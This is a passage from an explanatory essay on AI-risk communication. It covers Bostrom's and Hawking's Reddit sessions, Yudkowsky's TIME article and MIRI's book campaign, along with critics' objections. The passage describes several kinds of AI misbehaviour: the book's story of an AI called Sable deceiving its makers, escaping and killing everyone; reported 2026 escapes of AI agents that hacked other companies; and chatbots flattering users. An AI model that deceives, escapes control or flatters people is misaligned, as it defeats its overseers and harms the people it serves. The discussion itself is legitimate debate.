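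Readers sometimes explained things better than the guest. A student debater thought that Bostrom had contradicted himself, because he had written in one article that a war between the United States and Russia was the war most likely to cause extinction, and in a later one that such a war would not cause it. Bostrom distinguished the biggest risk at the time, perhaps nuclear war, from larger future risks such as superintelligence. He considered the risk from superintelligence in 2014 "basically zero". Another reader addressed the supposed contradiction directly, with the example of a shopper whose most likely way to die that day may be getting hit by a car on the way to the shop, but who will probably get home.

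### Hawking's session and the press

Stephen Hawking's session on the same forum in 2015 attracted much more attention. Hawking was not an AI researcher, but he sat on the scientific advisory board of Tegmark's Future of Life Institute and was the researchers' most famous ally. Users posted more than 2,300 comments within two hours of the thread's opening in July, and many of the top questions were about AI, according to CNNMoney's *Stephen Hawking hosts his first Reddit AMA* (2015).

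According to the sponsors' press release, Nokia and WIRED's *Stephen Hawking Answers Questions About The Future Of Technology, Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the total passed nine thousand, and within days the session was the third-largest in Reddit's history. Nokia, which by then mainly made telecoms network equipment, and the magazine were running a publicity campaign about technology, so they had an interest in advertising a large number.

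Hawking's session worked differently because of his disability. He chose which questions to answer, and the moderators posted his answers once he had written them, as they explained in the introduction to Hawking's *Science AMA Series* (2015). The answers were not ready until October, ten weeks after the questions, so nobody could press him on a point and the session was more like a written interview. Quartz's *Stephen Hawking* counted nine answers, about one for every thousand comments.

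Tegmark reprinted Hawking's answers on AI in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015). A teacher of AI described having "The Terminator Conversation" with every class, telling students that the press exaggerated the dangers and that the real one was unpredictable behaviour in complex code that nobody fully understood. Hawking agreed about the press and wrote that "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." A person in charge of a hydroelectric project does not hate ants, he explained, but if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants." The image is easy to remember and corrects the idea of an evil robot, but it makes his disagreement with the teacher easy to miss. The teacher was worried about code that goes wrong in unusual cases, while Hawking was worried about a machine that works extremely well towards the wrong goal.

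A biologist asked why an AI would compete with people, since living things compete only because billions of years of selection have shaped them to. Hawking agreed that a designed machine could have any goals, but replied with the instrumental convergence argument, which he credited to the researcher Steve Omohundro. Four years later, Zador made much the same objection as the biologist in *Don't Fear the Terminator*. Hawking's answer was a good one and had been on Reddit all that time, but not everyone who later thinks of the question will see a reply in an old thread.

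Tegmark reported that Hawking's session was "all over today's world news", and people who had given money to AI safety work were delighted to see Omohundro's argument in the technology press. Many reports, though, led with other answers. When one reader asked which mystery he found most intriguing, Hawking replied, "Women", and The Independent made this the headline of Feltman's *Stephen Hawking says 'women are the most intriguing mystery' in Reddit AMA* (2015). KSL's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* began with his favourite song and film. Quartz's headline was about robots and inequality, because Hawking had written that everyone could live in luxury if people shared the wealth that machines produced, but that most people would be miserably poor if the machines' owners prevented this.

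That answer received attention for the longest time. When Hawking died in March 2018, *Stephen Hawking's Warning on Robot Automation is More Relevant than Ever* returned to it, as did Boing Boing's *Stephen Hawking's final words to the internet* (2018), whose headline summarized it as "robots aren't the problem, capitalism is". Readers could take that as a reason to worry less about the machines themselves, the opposite of what Hawking had written about superintelligence in the same session.

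Bill Gates was another celebrity who helped. In his fourth Reddit session, in 2016, he took questions on subjects including AI regulation and Apple's dispute with the FBI over encryption. The World Economic Forum's report on the session, Hutt's *Bill Gates on Reddit* (2016), had a headline about his agreeing with Musk and Hawking on AI. Famous guests can introduce AI safety to people who would never open Bostrom's book, but they have little control over which of their remarks the press repeats.

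### What replaced the Reddit sessions

Reddit's science sessions owed part of their audience to the moderators. *Why science communicators should mourn the loss of reddit's Ask Me Anything* (McCloskey, 2018) reports that the head moderator of r/science admitted they had helped the sessions onto Reddit's front page by removing or hiding other popular posts. He defended this by saying that Reddit's users enjoy science but do not look for it. A big turnout was therefore weaker evidence of public curiosity than it appeared. In 2017 Reddit began to fill its front page from thousands of smaller forums, which made this harder to do. Questions dwindled, and r/science ended its series in May 2018.

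The main board for question sessions, r/IAmA, continued, but in July 2023 its volunteer moderators stopped inviting well-known guests and helping them prepare. They limited their work to removing spam and enforcing the rules. Quartz reported that they did this during a wider protest against Reddit's management. TheWrap's *Moderators of Reddit AMAs Stand Down Amid Protests* noted that users would find it harder to trust that guests were who they claimed to be.

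Researchers can still hold sessions there or elsewhere, as Soares did on the Effective Altruism Forum. AISafety.info, a website of answers to common questions, now does part of this work. The team behind it works with Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. In monthly threads on the Effective Altruism Forum, organisers invited people to ask anything about the subject, including questions they feared might sound stupid, and the team drew on the threads for the site. Replies in a thread can get buried, but later visitors to the site can look up an answer, and the team can improve it.

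In one of these threads, from 2023, a reader asked why people who fear extinction from AI explain so little about how it would happen. Some replied that a detailed plan would be an information hazard. One admitted they had not got round to writing one. Another worried that if the story involved hacking, people would conclude that secure software would solve the problem. A computational physicist answered that nobody would take the danger seriously without a realistic scenario, and objected to a popular one in which the AI builds microscopic robots. The physicist argued that no machine could design these by calculation alone, and that the experiments would take many years. An opponent replied that if human scientists needed 50 years, a superintelligence that worked a hundred times faster would need six months, but admitted to being very unsure of these figures. Bostrom's Reddit session contained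 no argument this specific, but visitors to the forum that hosted this thread are much more likely than Reddit's users to care about the subject already.

Some newer sessions are for an even narrower audience. In 2025 MIRI offered two online events as a bonus to people who preordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. At the first, in August, Soares was to talk with Tim Urban, who writes the popular blog Wait But Why, and then take questions. Both authors were to answer questions at the second, in September. MIRI called preorders "exceptionally helpful". The events make sense as a way to sell books and thank supporters, but few sceptics will buy a book in order to argue with its authors.

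### Evidence of an effect

Little is known about whether such sessions change anyone's mind. For *Investigating mediated public engagement with science on the “science” subreddit*, Chen, Hara and McKay (2021) sent a survey to 2,000 people who had commented in r/science sessions between June 2017 and April 2018, well after Bostrom's and Hawking's sessions. Only 146 completed the main questions. Three quarters were men, and 42% of those who answered the question called themselves scientists. While 92% thought the sessions helped inform them about science, 26% saw no effect on trust in science and 5% saw a harmful one.

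These were people's opinions of a forum they had chosen to join, and those who spent more of their Reddit time there tended to be more enthusiastic. The survey left out everyone who read without commenting. It also didn't compare what people believed before and after a session, which we would need to know to judge Bostrom's effort. Of the 70 scientists who completed Hara and colleagues' survey of hosts, about 95% called the experience positive and none called it negative. However, 315 had received the survey, and unhappy hosts may not have replied.

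The questions are more useful as evidence. *Addressing immediate public coronavirus (COVID-19) concerns through social media* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2020) analysed a session that two emergency doctors held on 11 March 2020. Researchers could study the AI threads in the same way, as long as they did not treat r/science users as representative of the general public. Readers asked both Bostrom and Hawking about jobs, although both men had come to talk about much larger dangers. Bostrom's reply on jobs scored higher in the voting than the question did, and Hawking's was the one that journalists still remembered more than two years later.

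## The case for sounding the alarm: Yudkowsky, Soares and the campaign around their book

Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence could be only a few years away, that it would kill everyone, and that nothing short of an international halt can prevent this. If they are right, a reader who finishes a careful book and concludes that the subject deserves more research has missed the main point. They want the public to hear their conclusion plainly, even if it sounds extreme.

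MIRI fears that legislators' usual compromises would weaken any serious bill until it achieved nothing. A weakened road safety law can still save some lives, but a treaty that stopped only half of the companies trying to build superintelligence would save nobody if one of the others succeeded. MIRI thinks that governments will pass and enforce strong enough laws "if and only if" policymakers understand that the alternative would kill everyone, including their own children. Because elected politicians want to please voters, MIRI also needs to reach the public. It hopes to persuade advisers with a background in national security, who are used to thinking about risk, but does not expect to win over most AI experts.

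Several people told MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic. The manager replied that many other groups already took the moderate line, although plenty of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. The manager also thought that audiences can tell when someone is trying to manage their reactions, and that a mild message would never produce drastic measures. MIRI accepts that some people will stop inviting it to meetings.

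In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares also argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who seems ashamed of being afraid of AI invites them to find the fear shameful. *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, his May 2025 announcement of the book, describes a "logjam" in which many people are alarmed but afraid of sounding alarmist, and each would find it easier to speak if the others did.

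*Book Review*, on Astral Codex Ten, a blog widely read among people who worry about AI, points out that the moderates and MIRI both believe what they say, and that each side also thinks its own message is better publicity. That coincidence is a reason for caution, since MIRI's bluntness may well be honest, but that does not show that it works.

### From research to public warning

MIRI had changed course before. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. He decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call alignment. In 2017 it began a new, engineering-heavy research programme, which Soares declared three years later had "largely failed", according to MIRI's 2024 strategy update. On 1 April 2022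 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new mission was "Death With Dignity" and put humanity's chance of survival at 0%, and a 2023 profile in TIME reported that he was not joking.

MIRI addressed the public mainly because people turned out to be more receptive than it had expected, not out of despair about research alone. In February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, Yudkowsky appeared on Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency. He told TIME that he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void, and people listened instead." Later that year MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a forum in the US Senate. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, opened it by asking guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe.

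When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, their median forecast was that human-level AI was nine years away. Yudkowsky had guessed that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years or more. If both figures are roughly right, safety research cannot finish in time unless somebody slows down the AI companies. Bourgon thought political efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but still more likely to than any other plan he knew of.

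Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote to the strategy update. She thought that MIRI was better at research than at publicity, and that governments and AI companies lacked technical evidence rather than philosophical arguments written for the public. Over the following one to three years, she also expected more from persuading the companies' decision-makers than from regulation. No government has agreed to a halt since then, so she was right not to expect much from regulation in the short term. MIRI could answer that companies in a race cannot stop on their own, however well they understand the evidence.

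### The TIME article

On 29 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky replied the same day in TIME. He respected the people who had signed and believed their pause would be better than nothing, but he had not signed because he thought the letter was "asking for too little."

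The letter had warned of AI that could compete with humans. Yudkowsky was more worried about what happens after AI becomes smarter than humans, and he thought a company might pass that point without noticing. He wrote that the most likely result of building such a machine with current methods was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Like Bostrom, he thought the machine would not need malice to do this.

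He then argued that a six-month pause would be too short to help. More than 60 years had passed between the first work on AI and the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half that time, or about 30 years. Engineers normally learn from failures, but he believed that a failure with superhuman AI would leave nobody alive to learn from it, so they would have to succeed on the first critical try. OpenAI's stated plan was to have a future AI do the alignment research, and Yudkowsky said that DeepMind had no plan. He added that many researchers privately expected a catastrophe but carried on because others would do the work if they left.

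In a passage unlike anything Bostrom or Russell had written, Yudkowsky quoted an email from his partner, whose daughter Nina had just lost her first tooth. He wrote that when people who understand the subject grieve because a child may not grow up, they are past the point of "playing political chess" about a six-month moratorium.

His demands followed from this:

- An indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies.
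- The closure of all large clusters of GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI.
- A limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train a system. Governments would have to lower it over the years, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips.
- A record of every GPU sold, and international agreements to prevent the work from moving to another country.

The passage about countries that refused to join caused the most anger. If intelligence showed that such a country was building a large cluster, Yudkowsky wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also wrote that countries with nuclear weapons should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

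Some critics called this a demand for violence, and others thought he wanted nuclear strikes on any country that did not sign. He answered both over the next two days. He argued that all law rests on force and that an honest writer says so without euphemism. He distinguished the lawful force of states from violence by individuals, which he did not endorse. He said he had meant that governments should destroy the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and that they should announce this well in advance so that nobody started a war by miscalculating. He cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He admitted that it would be extraordinary to enforce a treaty against a country that had not signed it, and he did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

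He was right about what he had written, and the article does not propose using nuclear weapons first. But the policy makes sense only to someone nearly as sure as he is. Suppose an airstrike carries a 5% chance of a nuclear war that would kill half of humanity, an expected loss of 2.5% of everyone alive. The strike is clearly worth it if the data centre would otherwise have a 99% chance of killing everyone, but it is the greater danger if that chance is 1%, at least counting only people alive today. So readers have to accept Yudkowsky's confidence before the airstrike can seem sane, and a magazine article gave him little room to justify that confidence.

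On 31 March a Fox News reporter, Peter Doocy, raised the article at a White House briefing. Asher (2023) describes the exchange in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks...*, for The Independent. Doocy said an expert from MIRI predicted everyone would die without an indefinite pause, and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she would agree "that does not sound good". She and others in the room chuckled, and she remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy, but is it?" he replied. She said the government had had a "comprehensive blueprint in place" since October, presumably the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which deals with problems such as discrimination and privacy.

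The clip is mostly remembered for the laughter, but Doocy also changed the message. The sentence he presented as a direct quotation was not in the article. It joined the article's most frightening phrase to the demand for a pause and left out that a machine smarter than people would do the killing. He then asked whether President Biden was worried that AI might become self-aware, though Yudkowsky had written that none of the danger depended on whether machines were conscious. Even so, an argument from a small institute in Berkeley had reached the White House in two days. MIRI reports that the article was TIME's most visited page for a week.

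### The Existential Risk Observatory

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit founded in 2021, hopes to have an effect by placing many op-eds. It believes that a better-informed public would lead to more researchers, money and government attention. It takes the worry about information hazards seriously but thinks that careful publicity does more good than harm. Like MIRI, it believes in warning the public, but its early articles asked the Dutch government for modest steps, such as funding more AI safety research, rather than for what MIRI demands.

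The Observatory's method is easy to copy. Its founders recruited academics as co-authors, hired a freelance publicist who had worked as a journalist, sent drafts to reporters interested in the subject, and tried again after rejections. It counted only seven other articles on AI and existential risk in Dutch national newspapers and magazines in 2021. The Observatory added two, in De Telegraaf and Het Parool, which met its target of a 25% increase.

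The two papers claimed about 1.2 million readers between them. The Observatory also cited research in which 15–20% of people who read an op-ed changed their opinion, about half of them lastingly. Multiplying these figures gives 90,000 to 120,000 lasting changes of mind from two articles, which is surely far too high, because most newspaper readers skip any given opinion piece, whereas persuasion researchers usually make sure that participants see the text. The Observatory's later experience is more believable evidence of the articles' effect. Over the next months, a leading columnist wrote about the risk and another journalist planned a major article. The founders concluded that most persuasion happens in conversation, and that an op-ed is useful largely because it gets the attention of a few influential people.

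### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

MIRI's whole argument is too long for an op-ed, and in 2024 the institute planned a short book for general readers, with a long online reference for the details. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. They say they are not exaggerating. The claim is still conditional, and MIRI would like humanity to build superintelligence one day, once people know how to do it safely.

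The argument begins with how companies make AI, which the book describes as "grown, not crafted". A language model consists of billions of numbers. During training, a program gives the model some text and has it predict the next word. The program then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each number would have improved the prediction, and adjusts them all. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can write essays and software, but nobody chose the numbers or can reliably tell from them what the model will do.

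The next step in the argument is that companies also train models to succeed at long, difficult tasks. Systems that persist and find ways round obstacles do better at these, so training favours systems that behave as if they want things.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs will end up wanting things their makers did not intend. They compare training with evolution, which favoured people who ate energy-rich food. This gave humans a taste for sweetness, and they later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides practically no energy. Someone who knew only what evolution selected for would hardly have predicted diet drinks. A superintelligence might likewise have strange tastes that fit its training well enough until it had the power to satisfy them in other ways. They think healthy, free humans are unlikely to be the best means of satisfying those tastes, and that humans would lose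 a conflict with something so much more capable.

In the academics' version, such as Bostrom's paperclip story and Russell's climate example, people give a machine the wrong goal. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody knows how to give a machine any particular goal, so choosing a better one would not help. Their version also avoids part of Melanie Mitchell's 2019 objection, because they agree with her that a machine's goals would develop along with its understanding, and they are frightened by that prospect.

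Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends heavily on the comparison with evolution. But AI companies can inspect their models, test them and show them examples of good behaviour, and evolution could do none of these things. Models also learn from human writing, and may pick up human values along with knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers can only test a system while it is too weak to take over, and have to hope that the results still hold once it is strong enough. I find it hard to see how anyone could settle this in advance, and a sympathetic reader is most likely to disagree with them on this point.

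Many chapters open with a parable. In one, bird-like aliens care deeply that a nest should hold a correct number of stones, and assume that any intelligent species would feel the same. The reader sees at once that the preference is arbitrary, and may then wonder whether a machine would find human preferences just as arbitrary. In another, Aztecs see a Spanish ship for the first time. They cannot picture a gun, but they could guess that people with such a ship might have other things they had never thought of. This parable is a better answer than the one Bostrom gave on Reddit to the reader who asked about bears and superbears. However, a parable makes a claim easy to grasp without showing that it is true. Critics also disagreed about how well these worked. A reader whom MIRI (2025) quoted on social media thought them "very well told", while Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complained of examples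 that "don't quite make sense".

The middle of the book tells a story in which an AI called Sable deceives its makers, escapes and eventually kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares present it as only one way extinction could happen. The story is at least a response to the complaint that people who fear extinction seldom describe it.

The last part of the book calls for a worldwide halt. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a very low limit, under which nobody could own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. MIRI put a draft treaty on the book's website on the day of publication. In November 2025 its governance researchers published a fuller draft agreement, which MIRI (2026) later summarised for general readers. Its researchers have also studied how countries could check on each other by tracking where AI chips are, checking that they aren't used for large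 training runs, and testing what finished models can do. Unlike *Superintelligence*, the book gives readers who are persuaded something specific to ask politicians for.

### The launch

Bensinger wrote in *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book* that the book was for "the widest possible audience". The campaign began with people who already agreed with its message. In May 2025, Soares asked them to order the book four months before publication, because advance orders count towards first-week sales and affect how many copies a publisher prints. The publishers had told him that 10,000 advance orders would give the book a good chance of reaching the bestseller list and that 20,000 "would be a big deal".

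In the comments on his announcement, a newcomer whose friend was terrified of AI asked why anyone who believed the threat was imminent would wait until September to publish. A MIRI employee answered that publishers normally take even longer, and that a self-published book would have reached far fewer people. Other readers thought the cover looked self-published.

The push for orders continued through release day. In August another employee, writing in a personal capacity, published *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which assured people who found Yudkowsky's other writing "off-putting or arrogant" that the book was more measured. MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) suggested buying a few copies as Christmas presents.

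The book reached seventh place on The New York Times's combined print and e-book nonfiction list, and eighth among hardbacks. MIRI later told its supporters that without their help "we might never have gotten on" the list. The ranking partly reflects how well MIRI organised its existing supporters, so it is weaker evidence of curiosity among other readers, though supporters who each buy a copy they want are not gaming the list.

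The endorsements are better evidence of reach beyond that circle. They came from people as different as the actress Whoopi Goldberg, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Ben Bernanke, who once ran the US central bank. MIRI had also approached people in national security, and Fiona Hill, a former White House official, called the book "serious in every respect".

Not all the endorsers accepted the book's argument. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had directed the Pentagon's AI centre, doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction, but conceded that his doubt might reflect "a failure of imagination on my part". Bengio praised the book for a "thought-provoking scenario", which does not amount to agreeing with its title.

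Soares appeared on Bannon's podcast, and the authors also gave interviews to the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, the science presenter Hank Green and the writer Sam Harris. MIRI (2025) reports that these appearances drew millions of views, so many more people have probably heard the argument than have read the book. MIRI's impression is that people take the danger more seriously when they hear of it from someone they already trust, which is a good reason to talk to both Bannon and Klein. MIRI acknowledges that journalists' reactions were polarised. The New Yorker and The Guardian listed the book among the best of the year.

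MIRI's accounts of the launch give ranks, prizes and views, but not the number of copies sold. Going by the publishers' estimate, first-week sales were probably around 10,000 or more, though the number a book needs for a given rank depends on its competitors that week. No sales figure comparable to Oxford's 250,000 for *Superintelligence* is available.

The campaign lost money, as MIRI had expected. MIRI reported that "the costs to produce and promote the book have far exceeded any income", without giving either amount. If the authors' share were a tenth of the hardback's $30 list price, they would have to sell more than 330,000 copies to bring in $1 million, and MIRI spent about $7.1 million on all its work in 2025. MIRI sees the book as a way to raise an alarm, so it doesn't count the loss as a failure. But it relies on donors to fund this work, and a fundraiser that winter raised just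 over $1.8 million, along with all the matching funds on offer, against a target of $6 million.

### The campaign in 2026

MIRI (2025) had called the launch a success, and despite the disappointing fundraiser, its communications team grew from 5 people to 13 by March 2026. By June the book was on sale in seven other languages, including Spanish, Japanese and Korean, with German and Mandarin editions to follow. Translations matter more to MIRI than to most authors, because a worldwide halt would need support in countries where few people read English. A British paperback came out in September, according to the bookseller The Nile (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2026).

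MIRI's *Announcing* introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news service that covers jobs, privacy and robots as well as extinction, in the hope that people who come for the other subjects will also take an interest in the long-term risks. This is a sensible change for an institute that had prided itself on giving only its starkest warning. It also suits the public, since readers who questioned Bostrom and Hawking on Reddit kept asking about work. MIRI has not softened its demand, however. The same newsletter reported an op-ed in The Hill, a newspaper read in Congress, that called on the US government to lead a global halt.

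Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book for its first anniversary. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) reviews a year in which AI agents escaped their makers' control. Agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and, in July, hacked into other companies. These events support the book's claims that training produces behaviour nobody intended and that companies may be slow to notice it. They do not test the claim that humanity would lose to a superintelligence, because people found and stopped the agents.

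That September an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned publicly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his charge that the companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Soon afterwards MIRI declared that "The global conversation on AI has begun", and linked this to Coxon's resignation, to calls from AI executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, and to the escaped agents. All of these came from inside the industry. The book may have prepared people to take them seriously, but its title still puts some readers off. Williams (2026), who had spent the year reading about AI for a blog on sustainable living, writes in *Book review* that he had not planned to read the book, and calls its title hyperbolic.

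## Objections to the alarm: certainty, tone and fear that goes too far

Some of the most careful criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came from people who also fear AI. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the chance of catastrophe below 25% and guesses that MIRI puts it at around 95–99%. Both figures are alarming, but they lead to different policies. Alexander and other moderates want to keep AI companies honest, help the more responsible ones and study how models form goals, then decide what else to do when the danger is clearer. By his account, MIRI thinks these measures are far too weak for the danger it expects.

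### More certainty than the argument supports

A reader who gives each of the four contested steps in MIRI's argument a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets about a 66% chance of extinction. At 70% per step the result is 24%, close to Alexander's limit, and reaching 96% requires being 99% sure of every step. So a person can find the whole argument plausible and still reject the claim in the book's title. The arithmetic doesn't justify dismissing the danger, though. Alexander finds it hard to choose sensible probabilities that leave less than a 5–10% chance of the worst outcome within the next decade.

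Clara Collier, who edits the magazine Asterisk and shares the general worry about superintelligence, rejects the claim that humanity "only gets one shot" at making it safe. She argues that this follows only if AI leaps from below human ability to far above it so fast that lessons from earlier systems no longer apply, a scenario known as a fast takeoff. She complains that Yudkowsky and Soares give this scenario two sentences in their introduction and never defend it. If progress is more gradual, engineers can study each generation of AI and learn from mistakes that people survive. Collier writes that most people working on the problem expect something like this, which is why they think the work is worth doing.

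Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. Max Harms, a novelist and MIRI researcher, explained why in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. Engineers already have a lot of relevant knowledge about spacecraft, but they get only one attempt to deflect the asteroid because nobody would survive a failure. Likewise, he argued that however smoothly AI improves, some system will be the first that could take over the world, and nobody will have practised on one like it. People can learn something from an AI that tries to take over and fails, but only about an easier problem.

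Harms added that the AI in the book's story, Sable, cannot improve itself much until long after people have lost control. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story that way to show that their argument does not need runaway self-improvement. They also say that thousands of superhuman AIs could bring about the same ending as one. Collier replied under Harms's post that her wording had been too extreme. She still thought the book's scenario makes sense only if there is a radical break between the first AI with general human-level abilities and the systems before it.

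Harms is right that there can be a first critical test even when progress is gradual. But he does not show that people would almost certainly fail it, and the claim in the book's title depends on that too. Practice on slightly weaker systems might improve the odds a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how much changes at the last step. Harms himself calls it "a hard call" whether the first dangerous AI will be very similar to current models. That uncertainty makes him more worried, which is reasonable, but it is a better argument for caution than for near-certainty of failure.

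The AI agent escapes of 2026 lent some support to both Collier and Harms. People could study what had gone wrong, as Collier would have expected. But Harms had written a year earlier that developers were already seeing "a steady trickle of red flags", too mild to make most of them change course. Even after the escapes, which were more serious, the companies kept building more capable systems.

Alexander found the same gap in the argument when he read the story. Sable becomes dangerous after its makers discover a new way to make it much more intelligent by running it on many more chips at once. Alexander calls this an unjustified assumption that turns a gradual process into a sudden one. He had worked on *AI 2027*, a rival scenario in which companies' AIs gradually become untrustworthy and people hand them the economy because doing so is profitable. If Yudkowsky and Soares think a sudden jump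 is likely, he writes, that is their main disagreement with everyone else, and they should spend more time defending it. Harms's point about self-improvement does not fully answer this, because the extra chips cause the first jump.

Collier also doubts that any evidence could change Yudkowsky and Soares's minds. Yudkowsky had concluded by 2006 that a superintelligence would have alien values, but he then expected programmers to design its mind by hand. The book now supports the same conclusion with the opposite fact, that companies grow AIs without designing their minds. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the danger comes from superintelligence itself, however people build it. That is consistent, but it means the chapter on how companies grow AI supports the conclusion less than a new reader will suppose. Collier adds that the harm chatbots have done so far has come from familiar motives.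 Some chatbots flatter their users, for example, because flattery keeps people coming back and makes money.

*I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a post by a sympathetic reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares state their claim inconsistently. They often limit it to techniques like those available today, but they also often state or imply it without that limit, as in their book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The limited claim could be true and everyone could still live, if researchers found better techniques before anyone built a superintelligence. The reader was quite sympathetic to the limited claim but thought the steps from it to the one in the title were dubious.

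Reviewers outside the field objected more to the kind of evidence than to any particular step in the argument. One, excerpted on the review-collecting website Book Marks, complained of "flat assertions and shaky analogies" instead of a scientific case. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence before one exists, which is true but leaves their confidence without experimental support. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review for the legal and security website Lawfare, has a title that is probably fairer to both sides, since an unsettled question may still turn out as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

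Which policies are justified depends partly on how certain the danger is. Collier argues that the proposed limit of eight advanced chips makes sense only to someone who accepts MIRI's whole account of how superintelligence will arrive, and that it would wreck the world economy. Harms replies that eight such chips cost more than $200,000, so few private owners would notice the limit, and that people could keep their current AI tools and would lose only future gains. This reply seems to understate the economic harm. The New Statesman (2025), a British political magazine, described OpenAI as "propping up the US economy", and an order to stop development would hit investment at once, even if ChatGPT kept working. A resulting recession would be worth accepting to avoid near-certain extinction, but if the risk were 5%, more people would want to try less drastic measures first.

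### A manner that puts people off

Stephen Marche reviewed the book for The New York Times alongside two others on AI (Simanaitis, 2025, *A.I. Primers*). He wrote that it "reads like a Scientology manual" and likened its digressions to being locked in a room with the most annoying students one met at college while they try magic mushrooms. The Guardian counted it among the year's best books, and Tegmark called it the most important of the decade. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long criticised the AI industry's claims, advised readers, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." He thought the truth lay somewhere between Marche's verdict and Tegmark's.

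Reviewers' opinions of the danger did not determine their opinions of the prose. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, thought the book should be a wake-up call but regretted that it was "such a chore to read". Alexander, who disputes much of the argument, would happily recommend it to ordinary people as an introduction. Critics also disagreed about which parts were bad. The New Statesman preferred the chapters about Sable to the rest of the book, while Alexander thought they read like "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi" and that each new twist gave readers another chance to decide the whole thing was crazy.

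Readers who bought the book liked it much more than Marche did. Soon after publication it averaged 4.8 out of 5 on Amazon and 4.3 on Goodreads, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and it later stood at 4.7 on Apple Books, from only 78 ratings. But these readers had chosen a book with that title, many of them at MIRI's urging, and someone who lost interest after reading Marche's review would not have rated it. The scores therefore show that hostile reviews were a poor guide to what already interested readers thought, but they are almost no help in judging whether the book's manner repelled everyone else.

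Yudkowsky's career gives some reason to distrust critics' taste. About fifteen years ago he wrote a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction to promote his ideas about reasoning. Alexander was among those who gently suggested this was a poor use of his time, and he now says nobody has ever been more wrong. Hundreds of thousands of people read it, and Alexander still meets students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who privately admit it led them to work on AI safety. *The end is nigh*, a hostile review in The Spectator, adds an incredulous "yes, really" when it mentions the fan fiction.

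That success may not carry over to the new campaign. A research field can grow by attracting a few hundred enthusiasts, even if the same writing annoys everybody else. A treaty needs support from ministers and voters who would never read fan fiction, so it matters if the writing annoys them. Alexander advised spending fewer words on bombing data centres. He would have said only that the treaty would follow the usual rules of arms control, which can end in military strikes. He says Yudkowsky and Soares instead made the passage "unmissable", in keeping with their policy of brutal honesty. He would rather have read more about how to get the major countries to agree.

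### Why the case is hard to make well

The physicist Michael Nielsen spent several months in 2023 trying to decide what he thought about extinction from AI. He concluded that the danger was real, but that his arguments would probably not change anyone's mind. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) observes that physicists quickly agreed that moving clocks run slow because the evidence was compelling. With AI, people revise their views on small points but seldom on the main one, unless their friends do. He thinks they fall back on "vibe and tribe" because good arguments are hard to make on this subject, and he describes three paradoxes that make them hard.

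Warnings about AI face an information hazard. A full description of how something could kill everyone would be the most convincing argument for alarm, but it would also show people how to do it. Responsible authors therefore stay vague, and critics dismiss them for it. Nielsen recalls an investor who complained that the pessimists never describe in convincing detail how things will go wrong. Nielsen understood the frustration but thought the vagueness was worth celebrating.

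His second paradox is that a strong enough warning leads people to prevent the disaster. If scientists in the early 1940s had found a convincing argument that a nuclear bomb would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build one. The scientists would then have had no disaster to point to, and later generations might have called them alarmists.

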